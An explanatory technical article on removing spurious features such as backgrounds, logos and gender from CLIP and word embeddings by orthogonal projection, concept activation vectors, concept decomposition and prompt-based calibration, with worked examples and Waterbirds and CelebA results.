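# Editing foundation model embeddings to remove spurious directions

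## What it means to edit an embedding

An embedding is a vector, typically a list of several hundred numbers, that a neural network (the encoder) produces for an input such as a photograph or a sentence. Inputs with similar content get vectors that are close together, so other programs can use the vectors instead of the original pixels or words. Training a good encoder takes a lot of data and computing power, so many developers download a large pretrained one, called a foundation model, and build small classifiers or search tools on its output. An encoder whose embeddings are used for several such tasks is called a shared encoder.

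Editing an embedding means changing the vector after the encoder has been trained. The aim is usually to remove a property of the input that later models should not use, such as a photo's background or a logo in its corner, while changing the rest of the vector as little as possible.

### Images and text in one space

Much of this research uses CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text, which output vectors in the same space. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the networks together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. At each step, they took a batch of $N = 32{,}768$ pairs and computed the cosine similarity of all $N \times N$ possible pairings of an image with a text. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors,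 so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Training raised the similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lowered that of the $N^2 - N$ false ones. As a result, the vector for a photo of a gull is close to the vector for the sentence "a photo of a gull".

This makes it possible to classify images with no further training. The user writes a description of each class, say "a photo of a landbird" and "a photo of a waterbird", and the text encoder turns each description into a vector $w_k$. With all vectors scaled to length 1, the probability of class $k$ for an image with embedding $x$ is

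$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(s\, w_k \cdot x)}{\sum_j \exp(s\, w_j \cdot x)},$$

where $s$ is a scale that CLIP learned in training. This is a zero-shot classifier. As Radford and colleagues point out, it is an ordinary linear classifier whose weights happen to come from the text encoder.

To train a linear probe, the developer freezes the encoder, computes embeddings for a set of labelled images and fits a linear classifier to them, usually by logistic regression. Unlike zero-shot classifiers, probes need labels, but they tend to be more accurate. On most of the datasets that Radford and colleagues tried, zero-shot CLIP was 10 to 25 percentage points less accurate than a probe trained on the same embeddings with the full training data.

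In both cases the prediction depends on a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates. So if changing the background moves the embedding in some direction, and the class weights have a component in that direction, the prediction moves too.

### Right answers for a wrong reason

A spurious feature is a cue that correlates with the right answer in the data but has no bearing on it. A model that relies on one gives right answers for the wrong reason. This is called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany who appeared to do arithmetic. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to involuntary cues from his trainer. Hans could not answer when he could not see the questioner's face, according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of such failures in machine learning.

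*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers, a neural network and an older design, that both had excellent test accuracy on a standard photo collection. Heatmaps of the pixels that contributed most to a "horse" decision highlighted the horse and rider for the neural network, but the lower left corner for the older classifier. About a fifth of the horse photos had a source tag in that corner. Cutting the tag out markedly weakened the older classifier's decision and barely changed the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a photo of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". Ordinary testing had not revealed this reliance on the tag, because the test photos came from the same collection and had the same tags.

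That classifier performed only one task, but a flaw in a shared encoder can reach every model built on it. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) examine this problem in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*. They traced similarities between CLIP embeddings to logos, and similarities between a medical variant's embeddings to writing on X-rays.

### Waterbirds, CelebA and the worst group

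Two image benchmarks, Waterbirds and CelebA, recur throughout this research. Both took their usual form in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). Waterbirds consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces, and the task is to tell blond hair from dark. The spurious feature is gender, since blond men make up just 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

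Each benchmark has four groups, one for every combination of class and spurious feature. Suppose that a classifier gets the following results on 1,000 bird photos (the numbers are invented):

| Group | Photos | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 700 | 693 | 99% |
| Landbird on water | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| Waterbird on water | 240 | 228 | 95% |
| Waterbird on land | 20 | 8 | 40% |
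| All photos | 1,000 | 957 | 95.7% |

The classifier in the table has an average accuracy of 95.7%, but it does worse than random guessing on waterbirds on land. That group is only 2% of the photos, so it has little effect on the average. A classifier that used only the background would get 940 of the 1,000 photos right, or 94.0%. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four groups. It is 40% for the classifier in the table and 0% for the one that uses only the background.

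Image classifiers can have high average accuracy but much lower accuracy on their worst group. A standard image network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group; on CelebA the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. CLIP has the same problem, and fitting a probe can make it much worse. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (Chuang, Jampani and colleagues, 2023) lists results for one of the smaller CLIP models on Waterbirds. The zero-shot classifier averages 77.3%, with 39.6% on its worst group. A linear probe on the same encoder's embeddings averages 93.5%, with 7.9% on its worst group. The probe learned to use the background because it was correlated with the training labels and easy to extract from the embedding.

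Measuring worst-group accuracy requires labeling the test images by group, and small groups make the result noisy. In the table above, a single photo of a waterbird on land changes it by five points. To reduce this noise, Sagawa and colleagues gave each class equal numbers of land and water backgrounds in the Waterbirds test set, then weighted the average accuracy by each group's share of the skewed training data. A good score may also depend on which birds are in the rare group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) still uses both benchmarks, along with a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels. In its tests, one earlier method's worst-group accuracy fell by about 34.7% when the mix of species in the rare group changed.

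### Removing a direction

The idea of repairing an embedding geometrically comes from work on word embeddings. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied embeddings trained on Google News, in which vector arithmetic produced the analogy in their title. They took the differences between ten pairs of word vectors, such as "she" minus "he" and "woman" minus "man". The differences were not parallel, but a single direction accounted for most of their variation, and they used it as the gender direction. They then removed the component along this direction from words that ought to be gender-neutral, such as "nurse", and kept it in words such as "grandmother". Crowd-workers judged 19% of the top 150 "she–he" analogies to be stereotyped before the edit and 6% after, while the score on a standard analogy test stayed at 57.0. Bolukbasi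 and colleagues credit Ben Schmidt with independently reaching a simpler version of the idea in 2015.

The operation is orthogonal projection. If $u$ is a vector of length 1 in the unwanted direction, the edited embedding is

$$x' = x - (x \cdot u)\,u.$$

The dot product $x \cdot u$ measures how far $x$ extends along $u$, and the formula subtracts that much of $u$ from $x$. To remove a subspace of several dimensions, one subtracts the corresponding term for each vector in a perpendicular set of unit vectors that spans it.

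Suppose an embedding has two dimensions. The first coordinate is a classifier's score, positive for waterbird and negative for landbird, and water in the background shifts the embedding along $u = (0.6, 0.8)$. A landbird on a neutral background sits at $(-1, 0)$. Over water it moves by $2u$ to $(0.2, 1.6)$, so the classifier labels it a waterbird. The dot product with $u$ is $0.2 \times 0.6 + 1.6 \times 0.8 = 1.4$. Subtracting $1.4u = (0.84, 1.12)$ leaves $(-0.64, 0.48)$, which the classifier correctly labels a landbird. The same bird over land starts at $(-2.2, -1.6)$ and ends at the same point, so the background no longer makes any difference.

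The edit also changes the bird's score on the neutral background, from $-1$ to $-0.64$, so it now has the same score on both backgrounds. The direction $u$ is not perpendicular to the score axis, so the projection removed some of the evidence about the bird along with the background. The fraction lost is the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions, here $0.6^2$ or 36%. The loss is zero when the directions are perpendicular and total when they coincide. Rescaling the edited vector to length 1, as CLIP does, brings the score back to $-0.8$.

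A poor estimate of $u$ causes a different problem. Suppose the developer estimates $u$ as $(0, 1)$, which has a cosine of 0.8 with the true direction. Projection then moves the embedding of the landbird over water to $(0.2, 0)$, and the classifier still misclassifies it.

### The assumption that features are directions

Everything above assumes that a spurious feature varies along a line, its spurious direction, or at least within a small subspace. This is a case of the linear representation hypothesis. In its usual version, changing a concept from one value to another while holding everything else fixed moves the embedding by some multiple of a fixed vector, whatever the input.

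*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the linear representation hypothesis "almost certainly false" for language models as a claim about all features, although many features are close enough to linear for linear methods to be useful. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) collect counterexamples, including models that place the days of the week on a circle. They argue that we can only say whether the hypothesis holds for a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. Successfully editing gender out of word vectors is therefore little evidence that the same approach will work for backgrounds in CLIP.

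Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) ran the most direct test for images in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, using 46 image encoders and ten changes of concept, such as two to three or clean to dirty. Within one kind of picture, such as handwritten digits or raised fingers, they matched similar images that differed in the concept and checked whether the differences between embeddings lined up. The differences lined up better than chance in 99.1% of tests. Directions estimated on one kind of picture and tried on another did better than chance in only 52.2% of tests, with rates for individual concepts ranging from 18.3% (dry to wet) to 99.3% (dog to horse).

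CLIP models did better than most. For the change from two to three, the CLIP model that Sonthalia and colleagues show in detail beat chance in all twelve transfers between kinds of picture, while a conventionally trained network failed to do so in eight. But a direction can beat chance and still remove little of a shift. CLIP's average cosines in those twelve transfers ranged from 0.08 to 0.29, and projecting out a direction with a cosine of 0.29 to a shift leaves about 96% of the shift's length. Some of what remains is unrelated difference between imperfectly matched images, so the 96% figure overstates how much of the concept survives. Even so, a background direction estimated from photos of birds might remove very little background information from the embeddings of dog photos.

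An embedding can also encode a feature outside the direction that best measures it. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) examined the word vectors edited by Bolukbasi and colleagues, using the 1,000 words that had been most gender-biased before the edit. Sorting these words into two clusters still recovered their original gender association with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 biased words and tested on 4,000 others recovered it with 88.9% accuracy, compared with 98.3% before. Some of this clustering may reflect legitimate meaning, since "nurse" and "receptionist" have more in common than a stereotype, but a classifier that screens job applicants' CVs using these vectors could still use the cluster in place of gender.

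### Steps of an edit, and where it can act

The developer normally starts by finding the direction, using labelled examples, descriptions in words, or heatmaps like those that exposed the horse classifier. The next step is to choose an edit. Plain projection is the simplest, but methods such as LEACE offer firmer guarantees. After LEACE, no linear classifier can predict a labelled concept better than a constant guess. The developer then applies the edit and tests the result on the group where the model performs worst and on clean inputs that never contained the spurious feature. It is not enough to show that a probe can no longer find the feature, because, as Lee and colleagues stress, whether a feature can be decoded from a representation and whether a model uses it are separate questions.

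Editing the text embedding changes the class descriptions. Chuang and colleagues do this by projecting out directions obtained from prompts about the background or gender. This requires no images, but it has no effect on a linear probe, which doesn't use text. Editing the image embedding affects probes, search tools and zero-shot classifiers. For a single linear score, the two edits are equivalent because $(Pw) \cdot x = w \cdot (Px)$, where $P$ is the projection, $w$ is the class vector and $x$ is the image embedding. They can still give different answers in CLIP, because rescaling the edited class vectors to length 1 may favour one class over another.

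Edits can also act earlier, at an inner layer of the encoder. Kauffmann and colleagues edited an early layer of CLIP by removing the feature maps (grids of activations, one for each learned pattern) that responded most strongly to text.

Finally, a developer can change the model's weights. CLIP's image encoder ends in a linear map followed by rescaling, so multiplying that map's matrix by $P$ builds the projection into the model without adding computation when the model runs. Everyone who downloads the edited encoder then gets the edit, including an ecologist who wants to sort photos by habitat into land and water.

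## Finding the direction to remove

Projection removes whatever direction the developer supplies, so a poor estimate can leave the spurious feature in place and delete something useful instead. Developers find directions by using example images, by writing prompts that describe the feature (covered in the next section), or by splitting the encoder into parts and looking for those that respond to the feature.

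### Concept activation vectors

The usual estimate from images is a concept activation vector (CAV). Been Kim and colleagues introduced CAVs in 2018 to test whether a network's predictions were sensitive to a concept such as stripes. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, used them to model spurious features and then suppress them. The procedure has four steps:

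1. Collect two sets of images, one with the feature and one without it.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at a chosen layer. For a shared encoder this is often the last layer, in which case the activations are the embeddings.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations.
4. Scale the classifier's weight vector to length 1. This is the CAV, and it points from the images without the feature towards those with it.

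The first step often takes the most work. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared several correction methods and found that many are hard to use because they need labels, which are often infeasible to produce by hand. They also tried a tool that clusters heatmaps so a person can label a whole cluster at once, but it worked poorly on complex features and very small groups.

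Which layer to edit depends on the feature. Networks tend to represent colours and edges in early layers and objects such as band-aids closer to the output. The developer also has to estimate the direction at the layer they will edit, because a direction from one layer has no meaning in another.

### Filter and pattern

The classifier in step 3 detects the feature well, but its weight vector may be a poor guide to how the feature changes the embedding. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) call the weight vector a filter and propose a different estimate of the direction, which they call the pattern. The distinction comes from brain imaging, where researchers had mistakenly read classifier weights as maps of brain activity.

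Let $a_i$ be the activation for image $i$, and let $t_i$ be 1 if the image has the feature and 0 otherwise. A filter predicts the label from the activation. With ridge regression, one of several classifiers in use, it is the $h$ that minimizes

$$\sum_i (t_i - h \cdot a_i - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert^2,$$

where $b$ is an offset and $\lambda$ penalizes large weights. The pattern goes the other way and predicts the activation from the label:

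$$\min_{h,\,b} \sum_i \lVert a_i - t_i h - b \rVert^2.$$

For a feature that is either present or absent, the solution is just the average activation with the feature minus the average without it.

To see how the two can differ, suppose that a logo always shifts a two-dimensional embedding by $(1, 0)$ and that brightness, which has nothing to do with the logo, shifts it by $(2, 1)$. Four photos then have these embeddings:

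| Photo | Embedding |
|---|---|
| Dark, no logo | (0, 0) |
| Dark, logo | (1, 0) |
| Bright, no logo | (2, 1) |
| Bright, logo | (3, 1) |

The first coordinate alone can't identify the photos with a logo, because it is 0 or 2 without a logo and 1 or 3 with one. Subtracting twice the second coordinate cancels the brightness and gives 0 without a logo and 1 with one, so the classifier's weights are proportional to $(1, -2)$. These weights detect the logo perfectly, but they point 63 degrees away from its true direction, and the larger weight is on a coordinate that the logo doesn't affect. The pattern is the difference between the group averages, $(2, 0.5) - (1, 0.5) = (1, 0)$, which is the logo's true direction.

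If the developer projects out the filter, the logo's shift goes from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.8, 0.4)$ and keeps 89% of its length. Projecting out the pattern removes the shift entirely. (It also reduces the brightness shift to $(0, 1)$, since the two shifts overlap.)

In general, the ridge filter is the pattern multiplied by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix, after a multiple of $\lambda$ is added to the matrix's diagonal. The inverse shrinks directions in which the activations vary a lot, which is useful for detection but harmful for estimating a direction. It also explains two other weaknesses that Pahde and colleagues describe. Multiplying a coordinate by 1,000 shrinks the filter's weight on it, and the filter depends on the strength of regularization, approaching the pattern when $\lambda$ is very large.

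The pattern has its own weakness because it includes every average difference between the two groups. Suppose that 90% of the photos with water in the background show waterbirds, compared with 10% of the photos with land. If bird and background have additive effects, the difference in averages is the full background shift plus 80% of the shift between a landbird and a waterbird. Projecting out this difference would damage the classifier's ability to tell the birds apart. To avoid this, one can compare only photos of the same class, or compute the difference within each class and average the results.

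Pahde and colleagues tested both estimates on images to which they had added a feature. They put timestamps on 1% of the melanoma photos in ISIC2019, a collection of skin-lesion images, and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group of another dataset. They also used FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds with interchangeable parts. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, the network they examined most closely, the filter was better at separating images with and without the feature, while the pattern was closer to the true change in activations. They recommend considering the filter for tasks that only require detecting the feature.

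The choice between a pattern and a filter can greatly affect the correction. When Pahde and colleagues fine-tuned VGG16 to ignore the timestamp direction, the share of heatmap relevance on the timestamp fell from 62% to 26% with the pattern, but only to 54–60% with the filters. In ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0, neither the pattern nor the filters reduced this share by more than three percentage points.

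### Checking the estimate with paired images

If the developer can add the feature to an image, they can test the estimated direction directly by measuring its cosine similarity to the change in activations when the feature is added. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) did this in *Reactive Model Correction* for a green box in FunnyBirds scenes and for bright reflections in ISIC2019 photos. For ISIC2019, they used heatmaps to cut reflections out of real photos, then overlaid the reflections on 1,000 photos without any, from the class in which reflections were common.

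They estimated each direction twice, once from the generated pairs and once from two groups of ordinary images in the data, one with the feature and one without. The table gives the average cosine similarity between each method's estimates and the true change in ResNet18.

| Feature | Images used for the estimate | Pattern | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green box (FunnyBirds) | Generated pairs | 0.824 | 0.101 |
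| Green box (FunnyBirds) | Ordinary subsets | 0.563 | 0.042 |
| Reflection (ISIC2019) | Generated pairs | 0.617 | 0.343 |
| Reflection (ISIC2019) | Ordinary subsets | 0.469 | 0.328 |

After projection, a shift with a cosine of $c$ to the removed direction keeps $\sqrt{1 - c^2}$ of its length. That is 57% for a cosine of 0.824, 79% for 0.617 and 88% for 0.469. The green-box filter has a cosine of only 0.101, so projecting it out would keep 99.5% of the length and barely affect the box.

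Even with the best scores, removing the direction leaves more than half of the shift's length. But the pattern from generated pairs is the average of the same changes that Bareeva and colleagues scored it against, so 0.824 and 0.617 are probably close to the best any single direction could score. The lower score for reflections suggests that reflections shift the embeddings of different photos in different directions, which a better estimate of one direction wouldn't fix.

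Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, calculate two scores for an estimated direction. The sample-wise score averages the cosines between the estimate and each image's shift, as in the table. The overall score is the cosine between the estimate and the average shift. Removing a direction with an overall score of 1 removes the average shift completely. The shifts that remain in individual images average out to zero, so they don't push a linear classifier's predictions consistently one way. In VGG-16, patterns had overall scores above 0.9, compared with less than 0.6 for the filters. Sample-wise scores were generally lower, partly because some additions barely change the image, such as a black timestamp on a dark background.

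Bareeva and colleagues repeated their comparison with two more networks and two more skin-photo features, band-aids and skin markings. The pattern beat the filter in 21 of the 24 comparisons. All three exceptions were in EfficientNet-B0 with ordinary subsets, where the pattern's cosine was −0.08 for band-aids and −0.01 for skin markings, so those directions were nearly perpendicular to the true change and useless for removing it. Generated pairs raised the cosines to 0.45 and 0.44. One likely reason for the low band-aid cosine is that band-aids in ISIC2019 mostly appear next to ordinary moles, while the comparison photos came from the whole dataset, so the groups differed in diagnosis as well as in band-aids.

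Pairs solve that problem because the rest of the image stays the same or nearly the same. In one FunnyBirds scene the green box hides much of the bird's beak, so the difference in activations also reflects the hidden beak. Using many pairs reduces this error if the box hides different things in different images. The network may also represent a pasted band-aid differently from a real one, in which case a high score on the pairs is weak evidence of how well the method works on real photos.

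### Accurate probes with the wrong direction

Even without pairs, the accuracy with which a CAV's classifier detects the feature is an unreliable way to judge the CAV. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) shows why, using 148 object concepts, such as "horse" and "car", and a ResNet50 trained on ordinary photographs.

They first trained a probe for each concept on 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then ran the horse probe, for example, on more images without horses and collected 50 that it wrongly labelled as containing one. Finally, they trained a second probe to tell these false positives from ordinary images without horses. The second probe's training images contained no horses, but it could learn the surroundings that had caused the first probe's errors.

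Across the 148 concepts, the second kind of probe detected the real object with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the standard probe and 50% for guessing. The directions from the two probes had an average cosine of 0.62, while the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which tend to appear in similar rooms, had a cosine of 0.44. Much of what the standard probes detected was therefore probably context. For example, the images that scored highest for "car" contained roads, vegetation and buildings as well as cars.

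Switching to the pattern did not help here. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that patterns and filters were surprisingly similar and that visualizations of the two were usually indistinguishable. This is compatible with the results above, because the pattern corrects for variation that is unrelated to the feature. If most photos of cars also contain roads, the average difference contains roads too. More photos from the same source would only make the estimate of this mixed direction more precise.

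Information about the object's location did help. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained some probes to match outlines of the object, so that each position in the image was meant to contribute to the score only if the object was there. For cars, the resulting direction responded more to shiny metal than to roads. They also subtracted from a standard CAV the component it shared with the false-positive direction, and road and vegetation features became much less prominent in a visualization of the "car" direction. Both methods could be useful for a spurious object such as a ruler, though outlines take more work than labels and don't suit a feature that covers the whole image, such as a change in brightness.

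These studies all edited or examined the inner layers of convolutional networks, most of which were trained for a specific task. The formulas work just as well on CLIP embeddings, but the cosines may be quite different.

### Splitting CLIP into describable parts

With CLIP, one can find directions to remove without labelling images for the spurious feature. CLIP embeds text and images in the same space, so one can split the image embeddings into components, find the text descriptions that best match each component, and remove the components whose descriptions are about the background.

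Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, split the 512-dimensional embeddings of a small CLIP model into 50 concepts. They started with singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the perpendicular directions that account for most of the variation in a set of vectors. These directions are often hard to interpret. Any rotation of them within the same 50-dimensional subspace reconstructs the embeddings equally well, so Zhao and colleagues used Varimax, a method from the 1950s, to find the rotation that makes each image score high on a few concepts and near zero on the rest. On ordinary photos, one rotated concept corresponded to butterflies feeding on flowers, while the comparable component from plain SVD mixed furniture with animals.

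They also checked whether the embeddings had special directions for the rotation to find. Pure noise has none, so randomly rotating each image's scores should not change the statistics of the whole set. Embeddings of real photos from a larger CLIP model clearly failed this test, while embeddings of white-noise images passed it, with p-values of 0.62 and 0.81 on the two statistics.

For Waterbirds, Zhao and colleagues wrote descriptions that each paired a type of bird with a type of background. They counted a concept as spurious if its best-matching descriptions had the same background but different birds. To edit an image's embedding, they set its scores on the spurious concepts to zero and rebuilt it from the remaining concepts. Apart from rescaling the data beforehand, this is an orthogonal projection that removes the spurious concepts and everything outside the 50-dimensional subspace.

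Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 38.1% to 60.7%. This is a gain of 22.6 percentage points, or 59% in relative terms, though Zhao and colleagues call it a 22.6% increase. Average accuracy also rose, from 84.8% to 89.6%. Rebuilding the embedding from all 50 concepts gave a worst-group accuracy of 39.0%, so nearly all of the gain came from removing the background concepts rather than from compression.

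The result on CelebA was much weaker. Zhao and colleagues treated eyeglasses, instead of gender, as the spurious feature, and worst-group accuracy rose from 74.2% to 75.1%. Rebuilding from all the concepts, without removing any, already gave 74.9%. There may have been little to gain from removing eyeglasses, so this isn't strong evidence against the method, but the evidence for a large improvement comes only from Waterbirds.

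Zhao and colleagues prove that Varimax recovers the true concepts if, among other conditions, the concepts vary independently. In the Waterbirds training set, birds and backgrounds are strongly correlated by design. The method worked anyway, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will separate a waterbird from the water behind it.

### Removing singular vectors from attention heads

Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, apply SVD to the encoder's weights instead of its embeddings. Their method, SITH, works on CLIP models built as transformers. Such a model divides the image into patches, and components called attention heads move information from the patches to a summary vector that becomes the embedding. Each head has a matrix $W$ that determines what information it moves. SVD writes this matrix as

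$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top,$$

where $u_i$ is a direction the head reads from its input, $v_i$ is the direction it writes to its output, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the connection.

SITH describes each $v_i$ with five phrases from a list of more than a million. It chooses the phrase whose CLIP embedding is closest to the vector, subtracts the part that this phrase accounts for, and then chooses another phrase to match the remainder, preferring phrases related to those already chosen. The phrases for one vector included "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". Another vector's phrases were all about the colour red.

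Gentile and colleagues examined the last four layers of a large CLIP model, which have 16 heads each and 64 singular vectors per head, or 4,096 vectors in total. For Waterbirds, they asked GPT-5-mini to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly each set of phrases related to backgrounds or locations. If the rating was 3 or more, they set the corresponding $\sigma_i$ to zero.

| Edit to the CLIP model | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
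|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Remove the same number of vectors at random | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Remove whole heads (TextSpan, an earlier method) | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Remove vectors rated 3 or more (SITH) | 82.7% | 70.6% |

Removing the same number of vectors at random did not help, so the vectors chosen by rating mattered. Removing them beat removing whole heads by only 2.6 points on the worst group, so most of the benefit seems to come from finding the right heads. Comparing the 70.6% with the 60.7% of Zhao and colleagues would be misleading, since the two studies used different CLIP models with different starting points.

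Setting $\sigma_i$ to zero is also a narrower edit than projecting $v_i$ out of the embedding, because it stops only one head from writing in that direction. Other heads and layers can still do so, which may preserve useful information but may also leave some of the background in the embedding.

Gentile and colleagues call SITH data-free, and it needs no images from the task, but it does use the average embedding of a large set of web images to correct for an offset between CLIP's image and text vectors. It depends more on the descriptions. Even 50 phrases do not reproduce every singular vector exactly, and Gentile and colleagues suspect that some vectors carry information that no phrase describes. A vector that responds to an unusual scanner artifact could get a harmless-sounding description and a rating of 1.

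### Choosing a source and spotting a bad estimate

Which source to use depends mainly on what images and labels the developer has.

| Available data | Source of the direction | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Images to which the feature can be added, such as a logo or timestamp | Pattern from generated pairs | The added object hides something or looks unnatural |
| Labelled images with and without the feature in the same class | Pattern from groups matched by class | The groups differ in other ways |
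| Outlines of the feature in each image | Probe trained to match the outlines | Unsuitable for features that cover the whole image |
| Unlabelled images and a CLIP-type encoder | Decomposition into described concepts | A concept mixes the feature with the class |
| No task images, but access to CLIP's weights | Singular vectors rated by their descriptions | The descriptions miss the feature |

Where pairs are possible, at least a few hundred are worth making, even if the estimate comes from another source. Some should be held out to test the estimate. A low overall cosine on held-out pairs is the clearest sign of a bad direction. If the overall cosine is high but the sample-wise cosine is low, the estimate may be fine, and the feature may need more than one direction.

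Without pairs, the developer can estimate the direction separately on two random halves of the images. If the two vectors are very different, there are too few examples or the estimate is too sensitive to noise. Agreement is weaker evidence that the direction is right, because both halves could share the same confounder. To check for one, the developer can look at the images that score highest on the direction and some from the middle of the range. If a supposed water direction ranks gulls on a car park above an empty lake, it is capturing birds.

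Heatmaps can reveal errors that the top images don't. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that many of their "building" directions relied on the upper corners of the image, possibly to detect sky. But a sensible heatmap is not enough reason to accept a direction. In three of the four datasets that Dreyer and colleagues used, heatmaps for filters and patterns highlighted the added feature about equally well, even though the filters were much further from the true change.

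## Projecting out directions described in words

A developer who can name a spurious feature can get a direction for it from CLIP's text encoder, without any images. But the embedding of "a photo of a water background" contains much more than water, and the result depends heavily on which part of it the developer removes.

### Removing everything the prompts span

Chuang and colleagues start with a prompt for each value of the spurious feature, such as a land background and a water background. They stack the prompts' embeddings as the columns of a matrix $A$ and multiply each class vector $z$ by

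$$P_0 = I - A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top.$$

In $P_0 z$, the factor $A^\top z$ lists the dot products of $z$ with the prompts. Multiplying by $(A^\top A)^{-1}$ turns these into the coefficients of the combination of prompts closest to $z$, and multiplying by $A$ builds that combination. Subtracting it from $z$ leaves a vector perpendicular to every prompt. With a single prompt $u$ of norm 1, $A^\top A = 1$ and the result is the ordinary projection $z - (z \cdot u)u$. With several prompts, the inverse corrects for their overlap. Without it, the formula would subtract their common part more than once.

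The overlap is large, and the prompts also overlap with the classes. Chuang and colleagues measured these cosine similarities in CLIP's text embeddings:

| Class description | Land | Water | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 0.75 | 0.66 | | |
| Waterbird | 0.65 | 0.70 | | |
| Dark hair | | | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Blond hair | | | 0.77 | 0.85 |

Each class prompt is more similar to the prompt for the feature it usually appears with, which Chuang and colleagues take as a sign that the classifier uses the background or gender. But this difference is small compared with the overall similarity between class and feature prompts. "Landbird" has a cosine of 0.66 even with the water prompt. Projecting out the "female" prompt alone would remove 72% of the squared length of "blond hair", and most of that is probably what all short photo captions have in common rather than gender.

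### Calibrating with pairs of prompts

To target the feature more precisely, Chuang and colleagues add pairs of prompts that describe the same class with different values of the spurious feature, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". After a good edit, the two embeddings $z_i$ and $z_j$ in a pair should be nearly equal. For a set $S$ of pairs, they look for the matrix $P$ that minimizes

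$$\lVert P - P_0 \rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{|S|} \sum_{(i,j) \in S} \lVert P z_i - P z_j \rVert^2.$$

The first term keeps $P$ close to the plain projection, and the second penalizes any difference that remains within a pair. To solve this, let $D$ be the matrix whose columns are the differences $z_i - z_j$, and let $\lambda' = \lambda/|S|$. Setting the derivative with respect to $P$ to zero gives $P - P_0 + \lambda' P D D^\top = 0$, so

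$$P^* = P_0\,(I + \lambda' D D^\top)^{-1}.$$

Applied to $D$, singular value decomposition gives perpendicular directions, each with a singular value $\sigma$ for how much the pairs differ along it. The inverse multiplies the component of $z$ along each of these directions by

$$\frac{1}{1 + \lambda' \sigma^2}$$

and leaves everything perpendicular to them unchanged. $P_0$ then removes the span of the original prompts as before.

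Chuang and colleagues use $\lambda = 1000$. If every pair differs by the same vector of length 0.3, then $\lambda'\sigma^2 = 1000 \times 0.09 = 90$, and the edit keeps 1/91, or about 1%, of the component along that vector. Along a direction where the average squared difference is only 0.001, it keeps half. The calibration is therefore a soft projection that almost deletes consistent differences and only weakens small ones, some of which may come from incidental wording.

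Applying the same matrix to a class vector also solves a second problem, which is to find the vector that stays close to the original while having nearly the same dot product with both prompts in each pair. For example, the new vector for "a photo of a doctor" is about equally similar to the vectors for the male and female versions of that prompt.

The pairs contain the class names, and Chuang and colleagues found that including them was important. The edit therefore depends on a particular list of classes, so a developer who publishes a shared encoder for unknown tasks can't compute it in advance.

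### The results in 2023

Chuang and colleagues call the plain projection Orth-Proj and the calibrated one Orth-Cali. They tested both on two CLIP models, one with a ResNet-50 image encoder and one with ViT-L/14, a larger transformer. These are the ResNet-50 results, with worst-group accuracy first and average accuracy in brackets.

| Edit to the class vectors | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
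| None | 39.6% (77.3%) | 75.9% (82.3%) |
| Orth-Proj | 48.1% (83.6%) | 61.4% (86.4%) |
| Calibration without $P_0$ | 55.6% (81.6%) | 81.6% (84.7%) |
| Orth-Cali | 74.0% (78.7%) | 82.2% (84.4%) |

On CelebA, plain projection raised average accuracy by four points but lowered worst-group accuracy by 14.5 points, so a developer who looked only at the average would have called it an improvement. Calibration reversed the drop in worst-group accuracy.

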